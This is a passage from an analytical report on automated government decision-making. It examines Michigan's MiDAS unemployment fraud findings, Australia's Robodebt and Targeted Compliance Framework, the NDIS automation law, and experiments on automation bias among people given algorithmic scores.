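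Files like these make it hard to say which findings a person decided. The label "with an investigator" covers everything from typing in a form to weighing the evidence. For the litigation, the agency estimated that only about 14.8 per cent of its fraud findings might have been automatic in the sense the plaintiffs meant, but in its own later review it counted 64 per cent of the unappealed findings as decided by the program.

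### The review of 2017

In February 2017 the agency settled an earlier federal class action, *Zynda v. Arwood*, by agreeing to review its automatic fraud findings. It chose to include all fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. Its parent department at the time, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, published the results that August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The table covers only findings that nobody had appealed. The numbers of reversals were calculated from the published percentages.

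| | Decided by the program alone | Also referred to an investigator | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 | 62,784 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% | 70% |
| Findings reversed (approximate) | 34,200 | 9,900 | 44,100 |

Michigan Public's *State review* had already reported a higher error rate of 93 per cent among the cases reviewed. The agency had started with a first batch of 22,427 findings. The headline applied the 93 per cent to all of the state's fraud findings, but by the agency's account, the cases it reviewed in 2016 were ones that the program had decided alone. If all 22,427 are among the 40,195 in the table, the remaining 17,768 had a reversal rate of about 75 per cent, and the two groups together give 85 per cent. The figures are therefore compatible, though 93 per cent describes only about a third of the unappealed findings.

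The agency's count of cases with some staff involvement changed during 2017, however. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave a figure of about 28,000 in May, but by August the count was 22,589. The agency may have removed findings that claimants had appealed, or it may have moved cases to the other category.

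### Did an investigator halve the error?

In Michigan, the circumstances of a case decided whether it reached an employee, whereas at the Board of Veterans' Appeals a lottery decided which drafts a second person read. The fall from 85 to 44 per cent therefore does not show that an investigator prevented about half the errors. If an employer objected by post, a member of staff could open the case, and if a claimant replied on paper, someone had to enter the reply. An unanswered online questionnaire needed no staff involvement. When the U.S. Department of Labor inspected the agency in 2015, it found that most of the intentional fraud cases it looked at were automatic findings for failure to reply.

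This matters because the 2017 reviewers overturned every finding that rested on a failure to reply. If three quarters of the program's findings were of this kind, and reviewers reversed the rest at the 44 per cent rate for investigators' findings, the program's overall reversal rate would be 75 + 0.25 × 44, or 86 per cent. That is almost the observed figure, even though the calculation assumes that investigators made no difference. The three-quarters share is assumed, and some findings with an investigator also rested on a failure to reply, as Davison's did. Still, the mix of cases could easily produce the difference.

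The percentages also leave out any claimant whom an investigator cleared, because a cleared claimant has no fraud finding to review. Suppose 100 claimants are accused, 85 of them did not commit fraud, and investigators rightly uphold the findings against the other 15. For 44 per cent of the remaining findings to be wrong, only about 12 wrong ones can remain, so investigators would have had to clear 73 of the 85, or about six in seven. If the two groups of cases had been alike, investigators would therefore have done far better than halving the number of errors. Officials following the program's own decision paths are unlikely to have managed that, which is another reason to suspect that the groups were different.

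Investigators also let errors through. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 findings with staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5 per cent. In 72 per cent of those reversals, the original finding was based on averaging wages over a quarter. In another 15 per cent the agency had since obtained new information from the claimant, and in 7.5 per cent information had reached the file after the decision. Without the reversals of wage-averaged findings, the reversal rate would have been about 13 per cent.

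Income spreading was therefore a systemic error that human investigators mostly left uncorrected. It was agency policy, and CSG had recommended it when the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. An investigator who followed the policy would confirm the result. To catch the error, she would have had to obtain weekly wages from an employer who had not supplied them, or reject the method.

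The 2017 reviewers' decisions are not a neutral standard either. The reviewers worked for the agency whose findings they were checking and may have shared some of its assumptions, so some findings they upheld could still be wrong. They may also have reversed some correct findings. After the Department of Labor disallowed wage averaging, they reversed findings based on it unless the employer produced a weekly breakdown, and the agency admitted that it was often hard to persuade employers to provide one. Some claimants who had hidden their earnings must have benefited.

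A claimant could also still owe money after a reversal. According to the agency's August announcement, in most cases people had received benefits to which they were not entitled but had not intended to commit fraud. The agency had an interest in presenting its errors this way, and a wage-averaged finding often leaves open whether there was any overpayment at all. Still, the statute draws the same distinction, and intent raises the amount owed on a $4,706 overpayment to $23,530 before interest.

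The review does establish that 44 per cent of the fraud findings that had reached an investigator did not hold up when the agency re-examined them. That is poor evidence that investigators are a safeguard, however much they contributed to the difference between that rate and the 85 per cent for findings made without one.

### The judges' figures

The agency's August announcement also mentioned that administrative law judges had reversed or modified 41 per cent of its decisions in the twelve months to September 2016. This figure measures something different from the 44 per cent. It covers all kinds of decision, not only fraud, and counts modifications as well as reversals. It comes from a year that began after automatic findings had ended. It also covers only decisions that someone thought worth appealing, and judges often heard facts that the agency had never had.

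Other counts of appeals came out worse for the agency. A state audit found that judges sided with it in only 21 per cent of non-fraud cases, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives the corresponding figure for fraud cases as 8 per cent and infers an error rate of 92 per cent. That inference goes too far, because an accusation that no judge affirmed is not always one that a judge examined and rejected. A representative complained to FOX 17 of travelling to fraud hearings only to learn on arrival that the case had been dismissed. As with the veterans, the appeals cover only contested decisions, and hardly anyone in Michigan contested theirs.

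### Why so few people appealed

Claimants resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the period through appeals, against 62,784 findings that they did not appeal. That is about 7 per cent. (The two numbers add up to 67,739, almost exactly the 67,740 "individuals" in a state spreadsheet that Judge Lawson cites. Since the agency counted 49,910 people, the spreadsheet probably lists cases.)

The notices explain much of this. The agency sent them to accounts people did not check and to old addresses, and it did not update MiDAS when the post office returned its mail. People who did receive a notice had to work out that two similar forms were connected and find their right of appeal on the back of the first. The agency did not mention that it could accept a late appeal for good cause. David Vela, an electrician, learned he had been accused of fraud when the agency began taking a quarter of his weekly pay.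 It had sent his notice to the wrong address two years earlier, and it kept taking his wages until a judge cleared him.

The agency was not to blame every time a claimant failed to respond. Someone opened the online account of Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, 22 times between the questionnaire and the fraud finding, and she admitted that she regularly deleted the agency's emails. But appeals were expensive even for people who did everything right. George Patterson, a millwright accused of owing $18,000, had kept a ledger of his claims. He spent $2,000 on a lawyer and won, then received another fraud finding for the same period.

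### Switching it off and paying back

Kruth reported that the agency established more than 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, over five times its yearly average. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, employees alerted the director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, that the system was finding fraud too often, and she had automatic fraud findings switched off around August 2015. The decisive human check came from employees who noticed the overall number of findings rather than from a reviewer examining a single case.

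In September 2015 a Department of Labor official wrote that an automated system may not make fraud determinations. The agency did not concede the point, and Moffet-Massey replied that her staff had found no such limit in the federal rules. The department formally found a violation that November. Michigan's statute already required the agency to designate representatives to examine claims, and Lawson thought it clear that MiDAS was not one. Late in 2016 the legislature approved a bill to write into law the agency's new practice of having trained staff decide every fraud case.

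The agency began refunding more than $20.8 million. By the time of the first review, the fund that received its penalties and interest had grown to about $155 million, from about $3 million in 2011, Michigan Public reported. The refunds were modest by comparison partly because many people had never paid. Among the reversals with staff involvement up to May 2017, the agency owed a refund in only 13 per cent, at roughly $800 each. The state also dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M*.

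Correcting a fraud finding did not always end its consequences. In January 2017 the agency went to bankruptcy court to preserve Cahoo's fraud debt, and about a month later it overturned the fraud finding. The head of the unit that collected overpayments could not halt a collection, and her staff told callers who disputed a finding to hang up and call customer service. Bridge Michigan found that judges cleared Felicia Christian, an assistant teacher, in 2018 and 2019, but that in 2020 the state was deducting nearly $300 from her benefits every two weeks for a debt she thought she had settled.

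### The courts and the question of damages

The *Zynda* settlement led to a new review of the findings but left open who should pay for the harm. Cahoo and the other four plaintiffs sued the contractors and several officials for damages. Lawson saw strong evidence that the procedures built into MiDAS failed "rudimentary due process requirements", but he refused to let the five represent everyone else, so the claims had to be argued largely person by person. Some claimants had received confusing notices and others none, and only some had been harmed by income spreading. Anyone who actually knew of the accusation might also have no claim about how the agency sent it. Three of the five had gone bankrupt without listing the claim among their assets.

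In the later summary-judgment ruling, Lawson dismissed Pak's claim and released three managers, but he kept the two companies in the case, along with Moffet-Massey and another senior official. FAST had argued that MiDAS was not a "person" whom anyone could sue. Lawson repeated an appeals court's earlier answer in the same litigation, that MiDAS "did not create itself". He also let the case against CSG proceed partly because the agency's tender, which CSG had helped draft, had called for software that could decide every type of issue "without staff intervention".

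A separate group of claimants sued the agency itself in the state courts. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three that people may claim money from the state for a violation of their constitutional rights if the law offers no other adequate remedy. About 40,000 workers could now sue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). The ruling came seven years after the agency switched off the automatic findings.

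### MiDAS after 2015, and its replacement

The agency kept using MiDAS, with staff reviewing every accusation of fraud, but the computer flags still harmed claimants. In the spring of 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy, the agency's computers flagged 540,000 of 1.7 million claims as possible fraud, and payments stopped for weeks or months while people tried to prove who they were. Some screening was necessary, because criminal rings were filing false claims. Gray, the former advocate, was by then running the agency, and he said that stopping a payment did not mean the agency believed the claimant had committed fraud. But the review came after payments had stopped, so claimants could be left without rent money before anyone looked at their cases.

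The software also made errors in claimants' favour. Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that a later state audit found the agency had programmed its fraud software incorrectly and set fraud penalties too low 49.4 per cent of the time. The auditors estimated that the agency may have missed $840 million in penalties.

In April 2023 the agency hired the consulting firm Deloitte to build a successor to MiDAS, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *New, modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing* (2023). The new system, MiUI, took over employers' taxes in February 2026 and benefits on 9 November 2026, after the old online service had been down for a week. *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026) reports that MiUI is meant to automate standard procedures so that staff have more time for complex claims. How well this division of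 labour protects claimants will depend on which cases the agency treats as standard, a category that included unanswered questionnaires under MiDAS.

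## Unlawful rules applied by computer: Robodebt and job-seeker payments in Australia

Michigan's investigators confirmed debts calculated from averaged wages because averaging was their agency's policy. Australia's federal government based a national debt programme, known publicly as Robodebt, on the same method. Between 2015 and 2019 it claimed money from several hundred thousand current and former benefit recipients. From 2022, a second Australian system unlawfully cancelled job seekers' payments, even though an official took part in each case. Both systems were rule-based, like Michigan's.

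### A debt made by division

Australian students and unemployed people on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the agency reduces that fortnight's payment according to what they earned. The tax office usually holds only one annual total per employer. Robodebt compared this total with the earnings the recipient had reported. If the tax figure was higher and the recipient did not supply better evidence, the program divided the annual total equally among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.

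For example, a man might be unemployed from July to December and receive $550 a fortnight. Under a simplified income test, the first $100 of fortnightly earnings does not affect the payment, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. In January he starts a job paying $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. By the end of June, when the Australian tax year closes, he has earned $26,000. Averaging this over 26 fortnights attributes $1,000 to each, including the 13 in which he truthfully reported no earnings.

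| July to December, per fortnight | What happened | What averaging shows |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $1,000 |
| Reduction under the income test | $0 | $450 |
| Payment due | $550 | $100 |
| Payment received | $550 | $550 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $450 |
| Apparent debt over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

He owes nothing, but appears to have hidden a job for six months. The agency could also add a 10 per cent recovery fee, which in this case would be $585.

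Averaging can also conceal a real overpayment. A woman who stays on the benefit all year and earns an unreported $200 in every second fortnight is overpaid $50 in each of those 13 fortnights, or $650 in all. Her average is $100 a fortnight, so she appears to owe nothing. The method is reliable only for people whose earnings hardly change. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar who wrote an expert report for the later public inquiry, noted in *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that many recipients do not work standard full-time hours. Students are especially exposed to these errors because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

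### The mistake came before the software

The program divided correctly, and the tax office's total was often correct too, but the method was legally wrong. Under the Social Security Act 1991, the payment for a fortnight depends on the income of that fortnight, and a person owes a debt only if she received more than the Act allowed, which an annual average cannot show. According to the published summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission's report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the way officials used averaging did not produce accurate results or comply with the Act's rules on income.

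Officials in the Department of Human Services, which ran the Centrelink welfare offices, developed the proposal, and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015. In December 2014, a lawyer in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, had advised that a debt calculated by averaging income over a year might not be consistent with the Act. The minister learned from an early briefing that the plan would need a change in the law. The version that went to Cabinet stated that no change was needed and did not explain that the agency would average incomes. The programmers therefore received an unlawful specification, and following it more faithfully would produce more unlawful debts.

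Centrelink staff also misread the income test themselves. Before 2015, they sometimes averaged incomes by hand. For many years, until December 2020, they also used a practice called income apportionment, spreading the earnings on a payslip across the days of a pay period that did not match the benefit fortnight. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found in 2023 that this practice was also unlawful.

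As in Michigan, an official who checked the invented man's file against the policy would confirm the debt. If she obtained his payslips, which would show no earnings before January, she could still reach the right result without noticing that the policy was unlawful.

### How each correction failed

Before Robodebt, staff did much of that work. They selected about 20,000 mismatches a year, contacted recipients and used their legal powers to get wage records from employers. At the height of the new system, in late 2016, the agency sent up to 20,000 letters a week. According to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*, if the comparison suggested an overpayment, a debt notice followed without human oversight. Catherine Holmes, the former chief justice of Queensland who led the Royal Commission, called the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm. Staff who averaged by hand would also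 have raised unlawful debts, but they could not have raised them as quickly, and they often collected evidence that made averaging unnecessary.

The new system required recipients to supply that evidence. The letters asked people to confirm or correct their income online, and the agency averaged their total income if they did not reply or could not document their fortnightly earnings. Some debts went back to the financial year 2010–11, so a former student might need payslips from a café that had since closed. Although the law required the agency to establish that a debt existed, in practice the recipient had to prove that it did not.

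Many people never tried to appeal. Sheehy and Ng explain in *The Challenges of AI Decision-Making in Government and Administrative Law* that people who did not know about the automation assumed someone had calculated and checked the overpayment, so they took the figure to be right. This belief discouraged appeals, although nobody had reviewed the decisions.

Those who did appeal could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose first tier heard welfare cases in private and did not publish its decisions. In March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, rejected a debt that rested on averaging, and the first tier went on to strike down the method in numerous cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department complied in each case but kept averaging other people's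 income. It did not challenge the rulings in the tribunal's second tier, which published its decisions and from which a case could go to the Federal Court. A first-tier ruling bound the department only in the case at hand, so losing there had little effect on the scheme, whereas a published defeat might have ended it.

Other warnings had as little effect. The Ombudsman reported on the system in April 2017 and recommended clearer letters and more help for recipients, but did not settle whether averaging was lawful. The Royal Commission later found that the departments had misled the Ombudsman's office. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and the department never asked the firm to finalise it. The agency redesigned its letters and website several times but continued to use averaging as the fallback.

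Public criticism did not stop the scheme either. It was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government persisted until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. Early in 2019 Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The agency then reduced the debt to zero, which left the judges little to decide. The case of Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the agency had taken, got further. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that averaging alone could not support a debt. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on that basis, and on the 27th it agreed to court orders in Amato's case. The orders declared that the information before the decision-maker could not have satisfied anyone that she owed the money. After more than four years,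 her lawsuit had ended the practice, which individual appeals could not do, because the government could no longer limit the result to one claimant.

### The bill and the blame

Published totals differ partly because they count different things. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* gives $1.73 billion in unlawful debts raised against more than 400,000 people, or around $4,000 each. Many debts were never paid, and the agency collected more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims.

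The government settled a class action for $1.2 billion in 2020. Most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, money the government had never been entitled to. Compensation came to $112 million, less than $300 for each of some 400,000 people, before legal costs. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million, after the Royal Commission had revealed much more about what officials had known. The Commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

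Holmes delivered her report on 7 July 2023, after 303 hours of hearings with 115 witnesses. In the preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she wrote that she had expected to find out how such an unreliable method became part of a government scheme, and was startled by the many other ways the scheme had failed the public interest. She attributed the failures to people and named several of them.

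Holmes found that Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to Cabinet as Minister for Social Services and later became prime minister, allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the papers no longer mentioned the need for new legislation. She found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of the Department of Human Services, did nothing of substance when she received information pointing to the illegality of averaging. She also found that Christian Porter, a later Minister for Social Services, could not rationally have been satisfied from what he knew that the scheme was lawful, and that Alan Tudge abused his power as Minister for Human Services by using recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism.

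Morrison rejected the findings against him and pointed out that his department had told Cabinet that no legislation was necessary. He described the document fairly, and his response also shows the problem with a chain of officials who each rely on the one before. Holmes referred other people for investigation in a sealed chapter. In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials, including Campbell, had breached the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times.

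### From "must" to "may"

While the Royal Commission was still taking evidence, another Australian welfare system was making unlawful decisions every month. Since 2018 the Targeted Compliance Framework has penalised people on unemployment benefits who miss their "mutual obligations", such as applying for a set number of jobs or attending appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and Services Australia, the renamed Department of Human Services, makes the payments. Private companies, paid by the government to help people find work, set most of the obligations.

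A job seeker gets demerits for missed tasks. After five demerits and two checks on whether she can do the tasks, she enters the penalty zone. She loses one week's payment for her first failure there and two weeks' payment for her second. After the third, Services Australia cancels the payment, and she has to wait four weeks and apply again.

Until 2022 the law required the decision-maker to apply the penalty if the person had persistently failed to meet obligations and had no reasonable excuse. In April 2022 Parliament changed the word "must" to "may", so an official now had to decide whether cancellation was the right response even when there was no excuse. The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

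The computer system did not change. In the penalty zone, a Services Australia official still investigated each failure and decided whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse. If the official found none, they recorded the failure and the system immediately cancelled the payment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that 964 people had lost their payments unlawfully in this way between April 2022 and July 2024. Another 45 people had their payments cancelled automatically under a different provision after DEWR had ordered the pause.

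A human was in the loop, since nothing happened until an official acted, and the official had examined part of the case. But the officials did not consider the discretion, and the system had no step at which they could. An official who thought cancellation too harsh could apparently have prevented it only by recording an excuse that she did not accept. The reviewers could therefore catch a wrong finding about an excuse, but the failure to consider the discretion affected every cancellation they let through.

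It is not known how many of the 964 would have kept their payments. Some officials would have cancelled the payments even if they had been given a choice. As in Ruth Hallam's case, where nobody asked about hardship, the decision could be unlawful even if its result was defensible. The maximum basic payment is below the poverty line that researchers use, and the Ombudsman said that losing it could be catastrophic.

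The 964 cancellations come to about 36 a month nationwide, few enough for officials to consider each one individually, so the number of cases does not explain why the cancellations were automated.

### Two teams and an assumption

DEWR told the Ombudsman that it had drafted the change from "must" to "may" to better reflect existing practice, and so had planned no changes to its processes. By its account, the policy team thought the lawyers understood how far cancellations were automatic, while the lawyers thought the policy team understood what the new wording meant. The lawyers later said that nobody had designed the amendment to support automated decisions.

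In April 2021 Services Australia read the draft bill, queried the removal of "must" and called it "critically important" to meet. After a meeting four days later, DEWR wrote that the bill would support existing policies and not change them. Services Australia raised nothing further. The Ombudsman acknowledges that the bill was large and that DEWR was preparing it quickly, but Services Australia had raised the issue a year before the law took effect, and resolving it then would have prevented the error.

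Quality checks could not find the error because they used the agencies' understanding of the law as their standard. DEWR reviewed demerits, trained decision-makers and tested new software releases against its business rules, but the Ombudsman could not be sure that these tests compared the software with the law. Services Australia had a system for spotting decisions that legislation did not support, but the people running it believed that automatic cancellation was lawful. More frequent checks against the same standard would not have found the error. Outside lawyers noticed it in September 2023 while advising DEWR on another matter.

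DEWR then took almost ten months to stop. It waited nearly six weeks before formally seeking advice, received a draft in March 2024, and paused the cancellations on 4 July. If cancellations were spread evenly, roughly a third of the 964 came after the lawyers' first warning. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have paused in September, when it knew only of a risk, but thought the draft gave it enough knowledge to act. By continuing, DEWR had apparently passed the risk to job seekers instead of bearing it itself. Because the advice was unfinished, DEWR could continue the payments policy as though the legal question were open, as had happened with the draft advice on Robodebt in 2018.

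As a safeguard, the 2022 law required the head of DEWR to issue a Digital Protections Framework covering natural justice, human rights, transparency, freedom from bias, privacy and accessibility. The department drafted one but postponed it after the Robodebt report so that it would be consistent with the government's wider reform of automated decisions. More than three years after Parliament imposed the duty, the department had still not issued the framework.

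### Repair

In its *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025), DEWR accepted all seven of the Ombudsman's recommendations. These included keeping the cancellations paused until the system complied with the law, and preparing ways to correct errors for large groups of people at once instead of case by case.

The software itself was also faulty. In April 2020, DEWR's technical staff found an error that kept an estimated 1,165 people in the penalty zone for too long. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte, which DEWR had hired to examine the system, found it increasingly unstable and could give no assurance about the integrity of the decisions it produced. The system was still malfunctioning that August, according to *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*, a report by the technology news site InnovationAus, although DEWR maintained that it had fixed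 the known faults.

A second inquiry, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), examined human decisions made at the private employment companies and the treatment of people whose payments the agencies had cancelled. According to ACOSS (2025), the national welfare council whose complaint helped prompt the investigations, the Ombudsman found the government's approach to putting things right unfair. ACOSS also objected that no strong independent body oversaw the companies, which received $1.2 billion a year. If a company employee wrongly records a missed appointment, that is an individual error, and restoring official discretion at the final stage would catch it only if the official checked how the demerits arose.

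By August 2026 DEWR had set up a process that invites people to claim compensation, and was still reporting on its work to administer the framework lawfully again. Inviting claims is simpler for an agency that does not know what each person lost, but it requires the first step from people who may have moved or may not realise that the letter could benefit them.

### A federal framework, still to be written

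The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider one legal framework for automation in public services, and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government agreed to consider the framework. The Attorney-General's Department opened a consultation in late 2024. In July 2026 the government made the framework one of five AI safety priorities and put the Attorney-General in charge of it, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The stated aim is fair, accurate and transparent decisions, but so far the government has only committed to developing the rules.

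In the meantime, safeguards differ between statutes. By 2024, 46 provisions in federal acts let a computer make decisions, and some had no safeguards. The public often cannot tell where agencies use these powers. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies that had them and found that four disclosed using them and none published its policies on their use. From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act will require organisations it covers to describe their automated decisions in their privacy policies, as Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Automated decision-making* explains.

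Disclosure would help outsiders spot a rule that conflicts with a statute, but it would not necessarily make an agency respond. Critics of Robodebt had worked out the averaging method by the end of 2016, but the government kept using it for almost three more years.

### Evaluative determinations

While the general framework was pending, the government went ahead with automation in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. It introduced a bill on 14 May 2026, and Parliament passed it on 19 August, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026). The automation provisions were to start seven days after the bill was signed into law.

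The law lets the CEO of the agency that runs the scheme arrange for a computer program to take administrative action, including "evaluative determinations". The term covers exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind, such as being satisfied that something is necessary. The bill named some provisions to which this applies and let the minister add others. To add an evaluative provision, the minister only had to be satisfied that doing so was appropriate. The CEO may replace a program's decision if it is not the correct or preferable one.

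The government's first argument for the bill is speed and quality. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes the purpose as using computers for some administrative tasks, such as processing claims and payments, with appropriate safeguards and oversight. According to the explanatory memorandum, a program might handle only part of an action, such as making a recommendation, while a person oversees the final decision. The government left some provisions for the minister to add later because the agency was still designing the systems. A defender could add that express authority is an improvement on Robodebt, which had no legal basis. The courts have also not settled whether a person must exercise every discretion personally, so Parliament may reasonably answer that question in advance.

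The most detailed criticism came from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) accept that automation could make the scheme faster and better, but object that, to their knowledge, no Australian law had ever expressly allowed a computer to exercise discretion. For example, they consider a program suitable for checking a name against a citizenship database, but not for judging whether someone would be at risk of poverty without a benefit, because an unusual case may fit none of the program's categories. They would allow an exception where automated discretion clearly benefits the person, but note that every example of automated action in the explanatory memorandum involved rejecting a claim.

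Brennan and colleagues also argue that the promised human oversight appears in the memorandum but not in the bill. The bill did provide for a standard operating procedure that would limit automation to the objective parts of an evaluative decision, but the CEO would write it and Parliament could not veto it. Only the CEO in person may replace a computer's decision. If the program made 1,000 mistakes a year, spending an hour on each would take more than half of her working year. Since the CEO cannot review her own decisions, Brennan and colleagues fear that the arrangement could also narrow people's right to an internal review.

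How much this matters will depend on the systems the agency builds. If a program only recommends a decision, an official can reject the recommendation without the CEO's power. If the program makes the decision, the staff who deal with the person cannot correct it, even when they clearly see a mistake. The critics think the second arrangement is likely, partly because assessors using the scheme's planned support-needs tool could request a new assessment but not change the result. The aged care tool that the government made mandatory in 2025 has a similar restriction.

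People with Disability Australia's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) proposed prohibiting all automated decision-making. Parliament instead required the agency's CEO to publish details of certain automated arrangements on its website at least seven days before they begin. Seven days is too short for an outsider to test whether a program's rules match the statute.

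The Senate also added protections for people accused of owing money (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)*, 2026). The agency must tell a participant that a debt exists and why, allow 28 days for a reply, and then explain any decision to recover it. People who have not kept records in the required format may offer other evidence. These duties address some of the worst features of Robodebt's procedure. But a recipient who has to show within 28 days that the agency's method is unlawful is not much better off than the people who received Robodebt letters, unless the agency then corrects the method for everyone else.

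New Zealand set a different limit on automation in the same year. Its new welfare law permits wider automation, and the minister, Louise Upston, said in the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026) that the ministry would use it for straightforward decisions that require no discretion. Such a rule would have required a person to decide whether to cancel a job seeker's payment in Australia, but it would not have prevented Robodebt, because dividing a year's income by 26 requires no discretion.

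## Experiments on people who receive algorithmic advice

A rule like New Zealand's, which reserves discretion for people, protects claimants only if those people use it, and that is less certain when a program has already proposed an answer. The cases from Michigan and Australia cannot settle whether a program's advice changes how officials use their discretion, because nobody knows what the same officials would have decided in the same files without the software. Experiments come closer to an answer by randomly assigning some people to receive a program's advice and others to receive different advice or none.

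Psychologists first documented automation bias in aviation and medicine, where the equipment is usually right and people rely on it every day. The evidence on officials who decide individual claims is more recent and more mixed.

### Risk scores in American courts

Much of the early work on public decisions concerned American criminal courts, where a judge deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial may see a statistical score for the defendant's risk of reoffending. In a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, laypeople read details of arrests and predicted how likely each defendant was to reoffend, with or without a risk score. Participants followed the score more closely when it put a black defendant at high risk or a white defendant at low risk, according to the summary by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. In a similar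 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, the score made no significant difference to participants' predictions, even when they learned that it was highly accurate or when they had an incentive to predict correctly.

Court records from Kentucky fit Green and Chen's result. The state made pretrial risk assessment mandatory in 2011, and Stevenson (2018) compared detention before and after. Judges released more defendants at first, but the increase had almost disappeared within a few years. Judges were also more likely to accept a low score for a white defendant and to override a similar score for a black one. This is weaker evidence than an experiment because other things may have changed in Kentucky, but it covers decisions by real judges about real defendants.

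Alon-Barkat and Busuioc saw two gaps in this research. The experiments compared people who received an algorithmic score with people who received no advice, but people might have reacted the same way to a score from a human expert. The experiments also could not test for automation bias, because participants had no other evidence that contradicted the score.

### Three teachers and a score

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked people in the Netherlands to imagine that they sat on the board of a secondary school. Dutch school boards can include parents and other volunteers, so laypeople do make such decisions. The school had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep two. For each teacher, respondents saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The teachers scored 8, 6 and 4. About half the respondents, chosen at random,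 read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scoring system, which was fictional, was 95 per cent accurate.

The score and the written evaluation always disagreed. The teacher with the score of 4 had either the best evaluation or the mixed one, never the worst, so respondents had to choose between the number and the text. The idea came from the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job over an algorithmic score despite a good record.

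In February 2020, 605 people took part. Of those who believed that an algorithm had produced the scores, 11.5 per cent dropped the teacher with the lowest score, compared with 11.9 per cent of those who believed that consultants had produced them. Roughly four in five people in each group instead dropped the teacher with the worst written evaluation. When the researchers repeated the test with 904 people in March, 10.8 per cent followed the algorithm's score and 9.5 per cent the consultants'. Across both samples, the shares were 11.1 and 10.5 per cent. Given the margin of error, the word "algorithm" could have raised the share from 10.5 to nearly 15 per cent, but is unlikely to have raised it further.

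These results count against one form of automation bias, in which people trust a machine more than a human expert who gives the same number. They are weaker evidence about whether respondents judged well, because the invented school had no right answer from which to calculate a catch rate. Anyone who believed the claim of 95 per cent accuracy had a reason to follow the score, or at least to hesitate, yet the score seems to have had almost no influence. In the first sample's algorithm group, 11.2 per cent of respondents dropped the remaining teacher, who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation, and practically the same share dropped the teacher with a 4.

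### A change of surname

Green and Chen's participants used the score unevenly. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this pattern selective adherence, people's tendency to follow advice mainly when it matches a stereotype they already hold. They tested for it in the March 2020 sample by varying the surname of the teacher with the score of 4. About half the respondents saw a typical Dutch surname, and the rest saw El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The main analysis covers the 792 respondents of Dutch descent.

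The table gives the percentage of respondents who dropped the lowest-scoring teacher. It also includes a sample of civil servants from February 2021.

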